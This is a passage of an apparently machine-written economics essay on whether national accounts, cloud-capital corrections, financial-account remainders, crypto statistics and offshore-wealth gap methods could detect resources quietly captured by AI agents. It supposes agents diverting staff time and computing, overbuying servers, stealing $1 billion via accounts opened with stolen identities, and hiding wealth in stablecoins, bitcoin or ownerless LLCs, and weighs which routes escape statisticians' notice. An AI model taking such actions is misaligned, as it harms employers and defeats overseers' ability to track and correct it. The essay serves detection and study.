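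Depreciation is a bigger problem for the conclusion. In his *Data Dashboard*, Dror Poleg calculates from BEA's tables that depreciation in 2024 was 24.4 percent of the recorded stock of intellectual property, compared with 13.7 percent for equipment and 2.8 percent for structures. Much of the extra capital income therefore only replaces old software. If the small company produces $10 of software every year and $10 of its existing software wears out, its net output is $100 and labor's net share is back at 60 percent. So treating software as investment should lower the net share much less than the gross share. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that the net share fell too, so the definition of investment probably doesn't explain the whole decline everywhere.

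The claim of "the whole of the fall" is also hard to reconcile with the evidence on owners who take their pay as profit. The studies use different measures and periods, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but their estimates can't simply be added up.

The argument may also explain little of the most recent decline. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025) puts investment in software that companies produce for themselves at $75.3 billion in 2020 and $97.4 billion in 2024, both roughly a third of one percent of GDP. This rules out only in-house software as a possible source, because R&D and purchased software are separate and much larger.

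Investment that remains outside the accounts can also distort measured productivity, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a company with ten workers sells $100 of goods a year. It then takes two of them off their usual work to redesign the business around a new technology, and sales fall to $80. Measured productivity drops by a fifth, although the two workers may have produced something worth $20 or more. Once the redesign is finished, all ten return to their usual work and sales rise to $120. Measured productivity is now too high, because part of the output comes from unrecorded capital. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

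To estimate the size of the effect, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson compared companies' market values with their recorded assets. If each dollar of computers adds several dollars to a company's market value, the company probably also has valuable capital that goes with the computers. After adjusting for intangibles related to hardware and software, they found that US total factor productivity, the output that measured inputs don't explain, was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. But a high share price can also reflect monopoly profits or excessive optimism.

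The J-curve offers an innocent explanation for data that might otherwise suggest captured resources. If agents divert $20 of a company's staff time and computing power to their own projects, sales fall to $80, just as they do during the redesign. A redesign should eventually raise sales, whereas diverted resources may never produce anything for the company. But many honest redesigns also fail, and executives can keep expecting results for years.

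### Capital rented through the cloud

With cloud computing, companies use machines that other companies own. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, preliminary draft, April 2026) examines how this affects the statistics. Its main indicator of how far AI has spread is the share of a sector's income that goes to AI-related capital, meaning software, data and computing equipment. The paper compares this with labor's share in the same sector.

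The new rules do cover some rented machines. If a company has a long-term contract for its own dedicated server in a data center and bears the operating risk, the United Nations draft treats the contract as a finance lease, so the server goes on the company's balance sheet. A software license of more than a year is also an asset. Shorter arrangements are current costs, and Highfill and colleagues include a three-month license for an AI code generator among them. Most companies get AI by paying for computing power by the hour or for access to a model by the word, and these payments are current costs too.

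During the consultation on the draft, someone pointed out that the section on AI did not mention AI services. The UN Statistics Division proposed adding five words about them to the section on cloud computing.

Bontadini and colleagues treat pay-per-use fees as rent for a "shadow" stock of capital, which companies use but do not own:

$$M = r \cdot K_{\text{shadow}}$$

M is what companies outside the AI industry pay for AI cloud services, and r is the cost of using one unit of AI capital for a year. In the accounts, M reduces these companies' value added, and the income from the machines appears in the cloud companies' profits. To correct the ratio of AI capital income to labor income in the sector that uses AI, they add the fees back:

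$$\left(\frac{s_K}{s_L}\right)_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\Pi + M}{wL}$$

Π is the sector's recorded income from its own AI capital, and wL is its wage bill. For the sector that produces AI, they subtract M from recorded capital income instead.

Suppose an economy has only retailers and cloud companies, and the retailers pay the cloud companies $15 a year for AI services.

| | Retailers | Cloud companies | Total |
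|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 | $20 | $80 |
| Recorded income from AI capital | $5 | $30 | $35 |
| Recorded ratio to wages | 8% | 150% | 44% |
| Corrected income from AI capital | $20 | $15 | $35 |
| Corrected ratio to wages | 33% | 75% | 44% |

Retailers depend heavily on AI, but the official figures make it look as if they hardly use it. Total capital income is still correct, because the $15 missing from the retailers' capital income is counted in the cloud companies' capital income.

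The two errors don't always cancel. If the cloud companies have little competition and charge $15 for services that cost them $10 to provide, the extra $5 is a rent, and the total overstates the return on the machines. When a German retailer uses an American cloud company, the errors end up in different countries, so neither country's total shows where companies are using the capital. The formula also treats the whole fee as payment for capital, although some of it pays for the cloud company's engineers and electricity. If that part is $6, the corrected ratio for retailers is 23 percent rather than 33.

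Bontadini and colleagues applied a version of the correction to US nonfarm business from 1987 to 2024. The share of income going to software capital began to rise sharply in 2017, but much of the rise was in industries that produce software. In other industries, the share of digital capital rose only modestly. Adding back payments for cloud services narrowed the gap appreciably. The adjusted figures show that companies use more digital capital than they own, but the researchers could not tell how much of it is AI because they could not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing.

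The correction has an awkward consequence for overbuying with an employer's money. Suppose that $3 of the retailers' $15 pays for computing power that their agents ordered and didn't need. In the official accounts, the $3 is a current cost like any other. In the corrected figures, it counts as AI capital and raises the ratio from 28 to 33 percent. An economist would see faster adoption of AI together with disappointing profits, which is also what the J-curve predicts for honest companies. (Bontadini and colleagues do not discuss agents with their own ends, so this application is an inference from their formula.)

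The cloud problem hides less of economy-wide absorption, because that depends on the total. Every server has an owner, and its purchase appears as investment wherever the owner is. But the AI capital share is still a poor guide to the number of machines, because it measures the income they earn. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was about 0.54 in an estimate covering nine industries in 12 countries between 1998 and 2019, far below the 1.25 that Karabarbounis and Neiman found. If 0.54 is right and the cost of capital halves relative to wages, companies use about 45 percent more capital per worker, but a capital share of income that started at 40 percent falls to 33 percent.

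In one of their simulations, the price of computing equipment and software falls by 10 percent a year. Their share of costs reaches zero within 30 years, and labor's share rises. Farming similarly became so productive that it now makes up a tiny part of rich economies. The indicator could therefore fall even as a country accumulated machines. Bontadini and colleagues warn that their data predate modern AI, which might change how companies combine tasks and push the elasticity above one. Until there are better estimates, neither a rise nor a fall in the AI capital share is good evidence about absorption.

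### Counting the chips themselves

A physical count would avoid some of these problems. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) compares AI to the steam engine. If anyone had compiled economic tables during the Industrial Revolution, the tables would have shown rising quantities of steam engines and cotton, but not that production had moved into factories. A count of factories and urban textile workers would have been an important addition.

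For AI chips, a count could correct the assumed lifetimes. A chip with an assumed three-year life is worth nothing in the accounts in its fourth year, but it may still work. An agent using a thousand such chips would be using capital valued at zero in official statistics. A count would also reveal missing chips. If a company has bought 10,000 and inspectors find 9,400 in its data centers, the other 600 need to be explained. The perpetual inventory method cannot reveal this discrepancy because it relies only on purchase records.

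Counting in units of computing power would also avoid a difficult question about prices. To turn spending on AI into a quantity, statisticians need to know how much more a dollar buys each year. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price of AI services, adjusted for the models' capabilities, fell by 38.5 percent a year between March 2023 and March 2026. The estimate rests on 19 model releases, with a plausible range of 14 to 56 percent. They also divide prices by a capability score whose scale is partly arbitrary. Scoring 150 rather than 130 doesn't make a model 15 percent more capable, and a scale with a different zero would give a different rate of decline. Chips differ in speed too, so counting them would not be enough, but engineers can measure how many operations a chip performs per second. Researchers already use chip sales to estimate the world's total AI computing power.

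A busy chip draws much more power than an idle one, so electricity use would show whether the chips are running. Coyle and Poquiz suggest national electricity output as a useful indicator of AI activity, and the meter at a single data center is more informative. When an agent has ordered more machines than its employer needs, the meter can help distinguish waste from something that deserves a closer look. If the extra machines run day and night, the company should be able to say what they are doing.

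Neither a count nor a meter shows whose work a chip is doing. Thousands of customers may share the same machines in a cloud data center, and according to the United Nations draft, work can shift between servers or even sites. To learn what an agent has been running, investigators would need the cloud company's records of which account ran each job, and records from the company using the agent of what it had asked the agent to do.

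## Following assets through the financial accounts

Money is easier to follow than machines, because a server can switch to a different job without leaving any record in the statistics, while every dollar in a bank account is a debt the bank owes to somebody. The financial accounts are the part of the national accounts that covers such debts. Nearly every asset in them has to match a debt somewhere else, so in principle they are a good place to look for an owner nobody has listed.

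### How the tables balance

Statisticians sort owners into sectors, such as households, companies, banks, government and the rest of the world, and their financial assets into instruments, such as deposits, loans, bonds and shares. Under the UN Statistics Division's draft rules, shares count as claims on the company that issued them, and the only financial asset without a matching debt is gold bullion that monetary authorities hold as a reserve.

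Each transaction produces four entries. When the bakery pays the workshop $20 for computers, the bakery gains computers and loses $20 in deposits, while the workshop records a sale and gains $20 in deposits. The island's bank owes its customers the same total as before, but it now owes $20 of that to the workshop instead of the bakery. If one of the four entries is missing, the accounts won't balance.

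The Federal Reserve's *Z.1* (2026), the guide to the US tables, describes a matrix with a row for each instrument and two columns for each sector, one for where its money came from and one for where it went. Each sector's two columns must have the same total. In each row, the funds that some sectors supply must equal the funds that others raise. Where the data don't agree, the Federal Reserve enters a discrepancy to make the totals match.

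The matrix shows how much companies have borrowed and how much banks have lent, but not how much of the companies' borrowing came from banks. Some statistical offices also publish "from-whom-to-whom" tables, which pair debtors with creditors. Such a table could narrow the search for a missing holder by showing whose debts have no known creditor.

Suppose the island's bank owes its customers $100. The companies report deposits of $40 and the households report $50. An AI agent controls the other $10 through an account that nobody has reported.

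| | Statisticians ask everyone | Statisticians treat households as the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Owed by the bank | $100 | $100 |
| Held by companies | $40 | $40 |
| Held by households | $50 | $60 |
| Held by nobody known | $10 | $0 |

If statisticians ask everyone, they find a gap of $10 and can start looking for the holder. If they don't ask households, and instead subtract the companies' $40 from the bank's $100 and assume that households have the rest, the gap disappears. The agent's $10 is then counted as the households' money, so they look richer than they are.

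### Households as the remainder

In the United States, the Federal Reserve uses the remainder method for many assets, including households' deposits, corporate shares and mutual fund shares. It takes a known total, subtracts what the other sectors hold and assumes the rest belongs to the household sector, which also includes nonprofit organizations. It has direct data for only a few household series, such as consumer credit.

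The method is sensible, since banks know what they owe and asking every household would be slow and expensive. But any owner that the Federal Reserve does not identify separately is counted with households, and the guide gives domestic hedge funds, private equity funds and personal trusts as examples. American "household" wealth presumably already includes some money that trading software manages for hedge funds.

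The Federal Reserve's *Supplementary tables* include a balance sheet for households alone, numbered S14.b since June 2026. The Federal Reserve produces it by subtracting nonprofits from the combined sector, which is itself calculated as a remainder. When the table was new, the Federal Reserve (2019) warned that any data problems from this method "come to rest" there. For example, religious organizations and very small nonprofits do not have to file with the tax authorities, so they are missing from the nonprofit figures. Their assets, such as a church's bank account, therefore count as household wealth.

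The Federal Reserve checks the remainder for households against sources such as the Survey of Consumer Finances when their data are available. If the remainder came to $60 and the households in the survey reported $50, somebody should ask about the difference. This check is probably the best chance of noticing a hidden holder in the US tables, but it isn't a very good one, because hedge funds, trusts and people who understate their savings would produce the same kind of difference.

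### One billion dollars in three forms

Suppose an agent takes $1 billion from an American company's bank account without permission. No published guide appears to discuss a case like this, so the entries below are inferences from the general rules.

The agent might move the money to an account it opened at another American bank with a stolen identity. American banks as a group still owe the $1 billion. Once the company reports the loss, the Federal Reserve subtracts a smaller corporate figure from the same total, so household deposits, the remainder, rise by $1 billion. This could take a while to reach the tables, because the Federal Reserve learns what nonfinancial companies hold largely from tax returns. If the company hasn't noticed the theft, it still reports the money as its own and the tables don't change.

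Suppose, for simplicity, that American households also own all of the company's shares, directly or through funds. If investors learn of the theft, the shares should lose roughly $1 billion in value. Household wealth is then the same as before, with $1 billion less in shares and $1 billion more in the bank. A $1 billion dividend to shareholders would change the balance sheets in exactly the same way.

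The income figures would differ, because a real dividend counts as household income, whereas after the theft the accounts would show households depositing $1 billion with no matching income. The mismatch would go into the household sector's discrepancy, which was already about minus $867 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Sector Discrepancy, Transactions*.

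The agent could instead convert the money into a stablecoin, a crypto token whose issuer tries to keep it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Most large issuers, such as Tether and Circle, hold reserves to back their coins. The IMF's *Crypto Assets Compilation Guide* (2026), a draft for global consultation, puts stablecoins that give their holders a claim on the issuer in a separate category under currency and deposits. If the agent buys $1 billion of new coins, the company's old deposit becomes part of the issuer's reserves, and the issuer owes $1 billion to whoever owns the coins.

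The issuer's books balance, but its financial reports do not show where the holders of its coins live. For Tether, which has its headquarters in El Salvador, the IMF suggests assuming that foreigners hold nearly all the coins. El Salvador's statisticians would then record a $1 billion debt to the rest of the world, but it might be that no country's statisticians would record the matching asset. If the issuer were American and the Federal Reserve treated its coins like other deposits, the remainder method would assign them to American households.

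SNA 2025 treats bitcoin as a nonproduced nonfinancial asset. It is nonfinancial because nobody owes anything to the person who holds it, and nonproduced because it isn't counted as the output of a production process. Purchases and sales go in the capital account, and holdings go on the balance sheet. Price changes and losses have their own accounts, which connect one year's balance sheet to the next. Bitcoin itself never enters the financial accounts, although the dollars people pay for it do.

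If the agent buys $1 billion of bitcoin from an American investor, the financial accounts show the investor's new deposit. The capital account should show the investor selling the bitcoin and somebody else buying it, but no buyer is recorded. Statisticians can count all the bitcoins on the public ledger, but that total covers the whole world. An American statistician can't subtract the known holdings from it and assign the rest to American households, because most of the rest may belong to people elsewhere.

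| | Bank deposit | Stablecoin | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the $1 billion | The bank | The issuer | Nobody |
| Where the purchase belongs | Financial account | Financial account | Capital account |
| Total to check against | What banks owe | What issuers owe | Coins in existence worldwide |
| Likely holder on paper | American households | American households or foreigners | Possibly nobody |

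An agent trying to avoid statisticians' notice would have little reason to use bitcoin, since a bank deposit already looks like household savings. But banks check their customers' identities and can freeze accounts, which probably matters much more to an agent that steals money than anything in the Federal Reserve's tables.

### How statisticians record theft and seizure

Statisticians record a large enough theft as an "other flow", as with the $3 that the bakery's agent siphoned off. Other flows go into one of two accounts. The revaluation account covers changes in price. Theft belongs in the account for other changes in the volume of assets and liabilities, which covers assets that appear, disappear or change hands without agreement. The UN Statistics Division's draft gives no figure for how large a theft has to be. A $1 billion theft should presumably qualify, but a few thousand stolen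 dollars would not, even if agents were stealing such amounts every day from companies that never shared information about their losses.

The IMF's *Recording Uncompensated Asset Seizures in Macroeconomic Statistics* states that when a government or any other institutional unit takes assets without full compensation, the taker records a gain in volume and the victim records a loss.

The victim's owners record a change in price instead. In the IMF's example, Company A owns Company B, which owns Company D, and a government seizes D. B has lost its shares in D, so B's country records a change in volume. A still has all its shares in B, but they are worth less, so A's country records a change in price. By the same reasoning, shareholders of the company that lost $1 billion would record a fall in the price of their shares, and in the household accounts the theft would look like an ordinary fall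 in share prices.

When an AI agent takes an asset, the gain is difficult to record because only an institutional unit can record one. The IMF's crypto guide gives an example of a hack in which nobody records a gain. A company starts the year with 100 bitcoins worth $30,000 each. It loses 40 to hacking, and the government seizes another 20.

| | Start of year | Loss or gain | End of year |
|---|---|---|---|
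| Company | $3 million | –$1.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Government | $0 | +$0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Total on balance sheets | $3 million | –$1.2 million | $1.8 million |

The hacked coins, worth $1.2 million, are no longer on anybody's balance sheet. This is reasonable in the example, because the keys are lost for good and nobody can spend the coins. If an agent had instead moved the coins to its own wallet, it could spend all 40, but a statistician who couldn't identify the taker would probably make the same entries.

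If the police later recovered the 40 coins and the government kept them, the coins would appear in the government's accounts as a gain with no matching loss, since the company had already written them off. The rules for this are fairly new. The IMF's *The Recording of Crypto Assets in Macroeconomic Statistics*, a decision about the manual for government accounts, notes that the people updating the SNA did not discuss government seizures of crypto assets. These seizures can be large, and according to the crypto guide, US agencies seized more than $1 billion in 2020.

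Statisticians also have to hear about a theft before they can record it. The IMF finds that governments generally do not keep central databases of crypto thefts, and most of the data come from private firms that analyze blockchains. For seizures, the IMF had to compile its own list of prominent cases from news reports.

### When every payment is lawful

The same $1 billion is even harder to see if the agent never steals anything. A purchasing agent that overbuys with its employer's money might order $1 billion of servers that the company does not need. The company's deposits fall by $1 billion and its equipment rises by $1 billion. The supplier records a sale and a new deposit, so all four entries are present and match.

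If the supplier is another American nonfinancial company, the deposit moves between companies in the same sector, so the sector's total deposits do not change. If the buyer has 60 days to pay, it owes the supplier trade credit until it pays, and this debt also stays inside the sector.

Purchases by AI agents might show up in the Federal Reserve's "financing gap" for nonfinancial corporations, which is roughly their capital spending minus the funds they generate themselves. The gap indicates how much they need to borrow. If agents at many companies ordered far too many servers, it would tend to widen. It would also widen in an investment boom that shareholders wanted, so a wide gap would be little more than a reason to look at what companies were buying.

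An agent that holds assets through a company can get $1 billion by selling services. The customer's deposits fall, the company's deposits rise, and if the company keeps the money, the owners' stake grows too. But the company might have no owners, like the LLC without members that Shawn Bayern described. The Federal Reserve assumes that the household sector holds all the equity in noncorporate businesses, which include many LLCs. If it counted Bayern's company this way, the recorded wealth of American households would rise by $1 billion, even though no household had a claim to the money.

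Setting up an ordinary corporation would not make the agent much easier to find. As with some other assets, the Federal Reserve assigns to households whatever corporate shares the other sectors do not hold.

Economy-wide absorption can happen without any hidden holder of assets. If it were happening, the financial accounts could show whether companies were paying for their machines with loans, bonds or their own profits.

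### What a wallet reveals

Crypto assets are the form of wealth an agent could most easily hold without a bank or a company. The IMF's guide is therefore relevant, although it is meant to help statisticians measure ordinary crypto holdings and is not about agents.

Anyone can read a public blockchain, a shared ledger of payments in bitcoin and similar assets. For each address, it shows the current balance and every payment in or out, with the time, the amount and the address at the other end. The Federal Reserve's tables contain nothing so detailed about any bank account. But the blockchain does not show the holder's name, country or sector, and national accountants need the country and sector to make an entry.

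Exchanges can supply some of the missing information. Large centralized exchanges usually hold their customers' keys, and various countries require them to verify customers' identities. Statisticians could therefore ask them for holdings by country and sector, and the IMF provides a model questionnaire. Published reports are much less useful. Coinbase, for example, reports how much of each major crypto asset it holds for customers worldwide, but not where the customers live. As a stopgap, the IMF suggests using revenue to divide the holdings between countries. American clients account for 83 percent of Coinbase's custody revenue, but Americans may own a different share of the coins.

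If an agent keeps its own keys, statisticians have no custodian to ask about its holdings. The agent can also use decentralized exchanges, where people trade directly through programs on the blockchain. The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, a standard for tax authorities, requires service providers to report their users' identities, wallet addresses and transfers. But the IMF expects gaps where platforms are decentralized or do not comply, and confidentiality rules may keep reported data from statisticians. For households, the IMF says targeted surveys are often the only direct source of data on crypto holdings. These surveys would not reach an agent, and a person who had forgotten about the agent would not report its wallet.

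Commercial analysts such as Chainalysis may do better, because they look for clusters of wallets that a single entity controls. If an agent spread $1 billion over a thousand wallets, such a firm might recognize them as one pool, which the national accounts could not do. Working out which country the pool belongs to is harder, because the methods the IMF lists rely on where an exchange is registered, where visitors to its website come from, or which ordinary currency people use to buy and sell coins. If an agent earned its coins by selling services and spent them on computing power, it might never use an exchange or an ordinary currency.

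Unrecorded crypto sometimes seems to affect a country's totals. In Vietnam's balance of payments, which records the country's dealings with the rest of the world, the discrepancy rose from less than $10 billion before 2022 to an average of $28 billion in 2022–24. IMF staff think unrecorded crypto transactions may explain part of the rise. But the discrepancy covers all of the country's residents together, so it can't be used to identify a particular wallet.

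Statisticians have already had to make up an owner for bitcoin. Miners, who run the computers that confirm bitcoin payments, receive new coins as part of their reward. The new standard treats these coins as a fee that all existing holders pay for the miners' service. Because nobody has a list of the holders, the IMF by convention treats them as a single "crypto community" that is always counted as foreign.

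Sato (2024) of the Bank of Japan objects in *Issues in measuring digital assets based on the 2025 SNA* that this community exists only on paper. If a country's miners earn new coins worth 90, the country records exports of 90, but no real country records the imports, so the world's accounts do not balance. Sato would prefer to divide the imports among the countries where the holders live, but there are no data on where they live.

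The convention is a closer precedent for recording an agent's wallet than the notional owner of a house in Portugal, because it lets statisticians make an entry for a holder without knowing who it is. They can do this because they know how many new coins miners received, but they would have no such figure for the coins agents control.

### More detailed tables

SNA 2025 should make some of this easier. It calls for more detailed breakdowns of financial assets and liabilities by instrument and subsector, according to a summary from EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The IMF's *Changes from BPM6* describes a similar change in the companion manual for cross-border statistics, which will show nonfinancial corporations separately from households. Stablecoins and bitcoin-like assets also get their own lines in the national accounts.

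The G20 countries are working on forms to collect the data. Stablecoin issuers would report how much each domestic sector and each foreign country holds. Exchanges and custodians would report their customers' holdings, with separate figures for seven crypto assets, including Bitcoin, Ether and Tether. The working group ran a test collection in the second half of 2025.

An unexplained $1 billion would be easier to notice in a table of stablecoins than in a table of all deposits. Separate figures for companies and households would also help if they came from direct reports, because fewer assets would then fall into the remainder. But someone still has to assign each wallet to a sector. The domestic sectors on the issuers' form include households, banks, money market funds, government, and private and public companies. An agent's wallet should go under the sector of whoever has a legal claim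 to the coins, but the issuer usually has no way of knowing who that is.

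## How hidden wealth has been found through gaps in the accounts

Statisticians often don't know who owns a financial asset, but economists have sometimes used gaps in the accounts to estimate hidden wealth. If one country records a debt to foreigners and no other country records the matching asset, the asset probably has an owner unknown to statisticians. The economist Gabriel Zucman used such mismatches to estimate how much wealth households keep in tax havens. His study is probably the best precedent for finding concealed resources with macroeconomic data.

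### Securities without owners

Added together, the world's countries owe more to foreigners than they own abroad. This should be impossible, because every foreign debt is another country's foreign asset. Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025) write in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023* that the figures look "as if Earth was owned in part by another planet". Statisticians have known about the problem since the 1970s, and the IMF has commissioned several reports on it.

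In *The missing wealth of nations*, Zucman (2012) attributes much of the mismatch to rich people's use of foreign banks. For example, a woman in Paris might open an account at a Swiss bank and use it to buy shares in a Luxembourg investment fund.

| Country | What its statisticians can see | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | A foreigner owns shares in a local fund | A liability |
| Switzerland | A local bank keeps foreign shares for a foreigner | Nothing |
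| France | Nothing, because no French bank is involved | Nothing |

Switzerland is right to record nothing, because no Swiss resident owns the shares or owes anything on them. The error is in France's accounts, which omit an asset.

This roundabout route made sense for someone avoiding tax. Luxembourg withheld no tax from payments to foreigners, and Swiss banks, unlike French banks, did not generally report their customers' income to the French authorities. A Swiss fund would not have avoided tax, because Switzerland withheld 35 percent of the income that Swiss companies paid out.

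Zucman added up every country's cross-border stocks, bonds and fund shares, filling in holdings that some countries do not publish, such as those of Cayman Islands hedge funds. At the end of 2008, countries owed foreigners $40 trillion in securities, but he found only $35.5 trillion of matching assets. The remaining $4.5 trillion, more than a tenth of the total, had no identifiable owner.

To assign this money to households with accounts in tax havens, he had to assume that countries correctly measured both what they owed and what governments, companies and customers of domestic banks owned. Neither assumption is exactly true. US surveys missed some hedge funds, for example, and China's holdings were uncertain by $100 billion to $200 billion.

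The best evidence for Zucman's explanation is where the gaps were. The two sides matched for about 90 percent of countries, and nearly half of the missing wealth was in funds in Luxembourg, Ireland and the Cayman Islands. Luxembourg alone owed about $2 trillion in fund shares and similar securities, of which he could trace $1.1 trillion. Ordinary reporting errors would be unlikely to be concentrated in so few places.

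According to separate data from the Swiss central bank, foreigners kept $1.5 trillion of non-Swiss securities in Swiss banks in 2008, about a third of the worldwide gap in recorded securities. Half of these were fund shares, and most funds on sale in Switzerland were from Luxembourg or Ireland. Income figures were also consistent with the gap. Countries reported paying $156 billion more investment income than they received, a return of about 3.5 percent on the missing securities, which is close to the average for recorded ones.

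People also keep cash in tax havens. Foreigners with wealth in Switzerland held about a quarter of it as deposits, and Zucman assumed the same was true elsewhere. This added $1.4 trillion and brought the total to $5.9 trillion, or 8 percent of the world's household financial wealth. About three-quarters of that total was missing from the statistics.

Zucman is less certain about how the money divides among countries. Swiss data list the owners of one type of deposit by country, but many of those owners are shell companies in places like Panama. Zucman assumed that the people behind these companies came from the same countries as the people who held deposits in their own names. For other tax havens he had little more than surveys of wealth managers, so he offered scenarios. If eurozone residents owned half of the unrecorded wealth, the eurozone was a net creditor to the rest of the world,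 although official figures showed it as the second-largest net debtor.

### What bank data and leaks added

In 2016, several financial centers, including Luxembourg, Hong Kong and Jersey, let the Bank for International Settlements publish how much the residents of each country had deposited there. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2018), in *Who owns the wealth in tax havens?*, used these figures to re-estimate how much of the world's offshore wealth belonged to each country. Offshore wealth in 2007 ranged from a few percent of GDP in Scandinavia to about 60 percent in some Gulf and Latin American countries. The new data cover only deposits, so the estimates depend on ownership of offshore securities being distributed among countries in the same way as ownership of deposits.

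Leaked files were a better test, since they often identified the people behind the shell companies. In 2007, the engineer Hervé Falciani copied the complete client list of HSBC's Swiss bank, which covered 30,412 clients and $118.4 billion. The clients' countries closely matched the pattern that Alstadsæter and colleagues had estimated for Swiss banks as a whole. The Panama Papers, records from a firm that created shell companies, also broadly agreed, except that Chinese owners were far more common than the estimates implied. Those owners may have been using shell companies to get around limits on foreign investment, or the estimates may have missed a lot of Chinese wealth.

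The same three economists, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019), then matched leaked client lists to Scandinavian wealth records in *Tax Evasion and Inequality*. They found that the richest 0.01 percent of households evaded about 25 percent of their taxes. Random audits had detected evasion of less than 5 percent of taxes at every level of wealth. The gap in the accounts could not have produced this result, because it doesn't show who owns the hidden wealth.

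Other economists have found more ordinary explanations for part of the gap. Milesi-Ferretti (2024), in *Missing Assets*, looked only at stocks and fund shares, where the mismatch was $2.8 trillion in 2022. Much of it involves shares held through money managers in the United Kingdom. Some of these shares probably belong to British residents whose holdings official surveys undercount, but he thinks most belong to investors in other countries.

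Diz Dias, Pastoris and colleagues (2024), in *Where are the hidden securities in external statistics?*, distinguish "hidden" securities from those that are merely "missing". For example, a family that invests through an online broker abroad may pay all its taxes, yet its securities may still be missing from the statistics. They find that the gap for all securities fell from $8.7 trillion in 2014 to $4.2 trillion in 2022. Better reporting, especially of central banks' reserves, may explain part of the fall, so the gap can shrink a great deal without anyone moving money.

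The newest estimate, by Faye, Zucman and colleagues, puts offshore financial wealth at about $13 trillion in 2023, or around 7 percent of household financial wealth and 10 percent of world GDP. Neither share has shown a clear trend since 2001. Godar and Vergara (2026) still use the 7 percent figure in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*.

The total depends heavily on corrections for bad data. Faye and colleagues raise recorded British holdings to allow for the undercount, which makes the gap smaller. They also add large Chinese companies registered in the Cayman Islands, such as Alibaba, which makes it bigger. Their gap for stocks and fund shares in 2022 is $5 trillion, nearly twice Milesi-Ferretti's. The order of magnitude seems reliable, but a change of a trillion dollars between one year and the next could easily be an artifact of the data.

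Much less of this wealth is now secret. In 2007–08, owners failed to report about 90 to 95 percent of it to tax authorities. Since 2017, banks in most financial centers have had to report foreigners' accounts, and governments pass the reports on to the owners' home countries. In 2024, governments exchanged data on 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025). That total includes ordinary accounts, such as those of people who once worked abroad. *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025) estimates from five countries' data that the reports may cover up to 70 percent of household offshore wealth. The campaign group Oxfam (2026) estimates that the untaxed part was $3.55 trillion in 2024.

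Offshore wealth stayed about the same size relative to the economy, while most of it probably stopped being hidden. A statistician who looked only at the gap in the accounts would not have noticed the change. This matters for AI agents because even a real, well-measured gap may provide very little evidence of what the owners are doing.

### Capital flight, shadow economies and shifted profits

Economists have looked for other hidden resources by similar means, with less certain results.

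Capital flight is money that leaves a country without appearing in its records. Ndikumana and Boyce (2025), in *New Estimates of Capital Flight from African Countries, 1970–2022*, measure it as a remainder:

$$\text{capital flight} = (\Delta D + F) - (C + \Delta R) + M$$

ΔD is the increase in foreign debt, and F is other incoming foreign investment. C is the current account deficit, roughly how much more the country spends abroad than it earns there, and ΔR is the increase in official reserves. M is an adjustment for false trade invoices. Suppose a country borrows $10 billion and receives $3 billion of investment. It needs $6 billion to cover its deficit and adds $2 billion to its reserves, which leaves $5 billion unexplained. If it reports selling $20 billion of copper but its customers report buying $22 billion, after subtracting freight costs, another $2 billion has probably stayed abroad.

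By this method, 30 African countries lost $2.7 trillion, in 2022 dollars, between 1970 and 2022. But the remainder also includes every error in the data. For Egypt, unexplained flows came to $288 billion and the trade adjustment was minus $213 billion, so the final figure depends on the difference between two large and doubtful numbers. Johannesen and Pirttilä (2016) conclude in *Capital flight and development* that the largest estimates of capital flight rest on imperfect methods with large margins of error, but that newer, smaller estimates are still worrying. For Russia in 2007, adding up unexplained flows gave roughly three times as much offshore wealth as the bank data did, partly because the total also included property and the wealth of emigrants.

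Some economists have used electricity consumption to estimate the size of shadow economies, meaning production that people conceal from the authorities. Suppose a country's official output falls from 100 to 60, but its electricity use falls only from 100 to 80. If each unit of output still needs as much power as before, true output is 80, and a quarter of it is hidden. Simon Johnson, Daniel Kaufmann and Andrei Shleifer used this approach in *The Unofficial Economy in Transition* (1997) and estimated that nearly half of Ukraine's output in 1995 was unofficial.

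The obvious weakness of the electricity method is its assumption that power use per unit of output stays constant. A half-empty factory still needs light and heat, so it uses more power for each unit it makes. If electricity per unit of output rose by a third in the example, the estimate of the hidden economy would fall to zero. Estimates based on cash have a similar problem. Economists take unusually high demand for banknotes as a sign of off-the-books trade, but Richard Porter and Ruth Judson of the Federal Reserve estimated in 1996 that 55 to 70 percent of US currency was outside the country.

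Multinational companies can move profits to low-tax countries by adjusting the prices that their subsidiaries charge one another. UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, notes that researchers have shown that reported profits respond to differences in tax rates. In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimate how much profit is moved by comparing profits with wages. Foreign-owned firms earn no more per dollar of wages than local firms in most countries, but many times more in tax havens. In Ireland, they reported about $8 of profit for each dollar of wages. If, hypothetically, Irish-owned firms earned 50 cents per dollar of wages, then $7.50 of the $8 was probably shifted from other countries. The paper estimates that multinationals shifted 36 percent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

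In *Offshore Profit Shifting and Aggregate Measurement*, Fatih Guvenen and co-authors divided each US multinational's worldwide profit among countries according to where it paid wages and made sales. This reassigned to the United States about 38 percent of the income recorded on US direct investment abroad. The correction raises measured US output and therefore slightly lowers labor's share of it.

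Critics object that a high ratio of profits to wages can be genuine. A drug factory with a few hundred workers and a valuable patent should earn more per worker than a bakery. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson have also shown that some US data on multinationals count the same profit twice, once in the subsidiary that earned it and again in the holding company that owns the subsidiary.

### Would these methods find AI agents?

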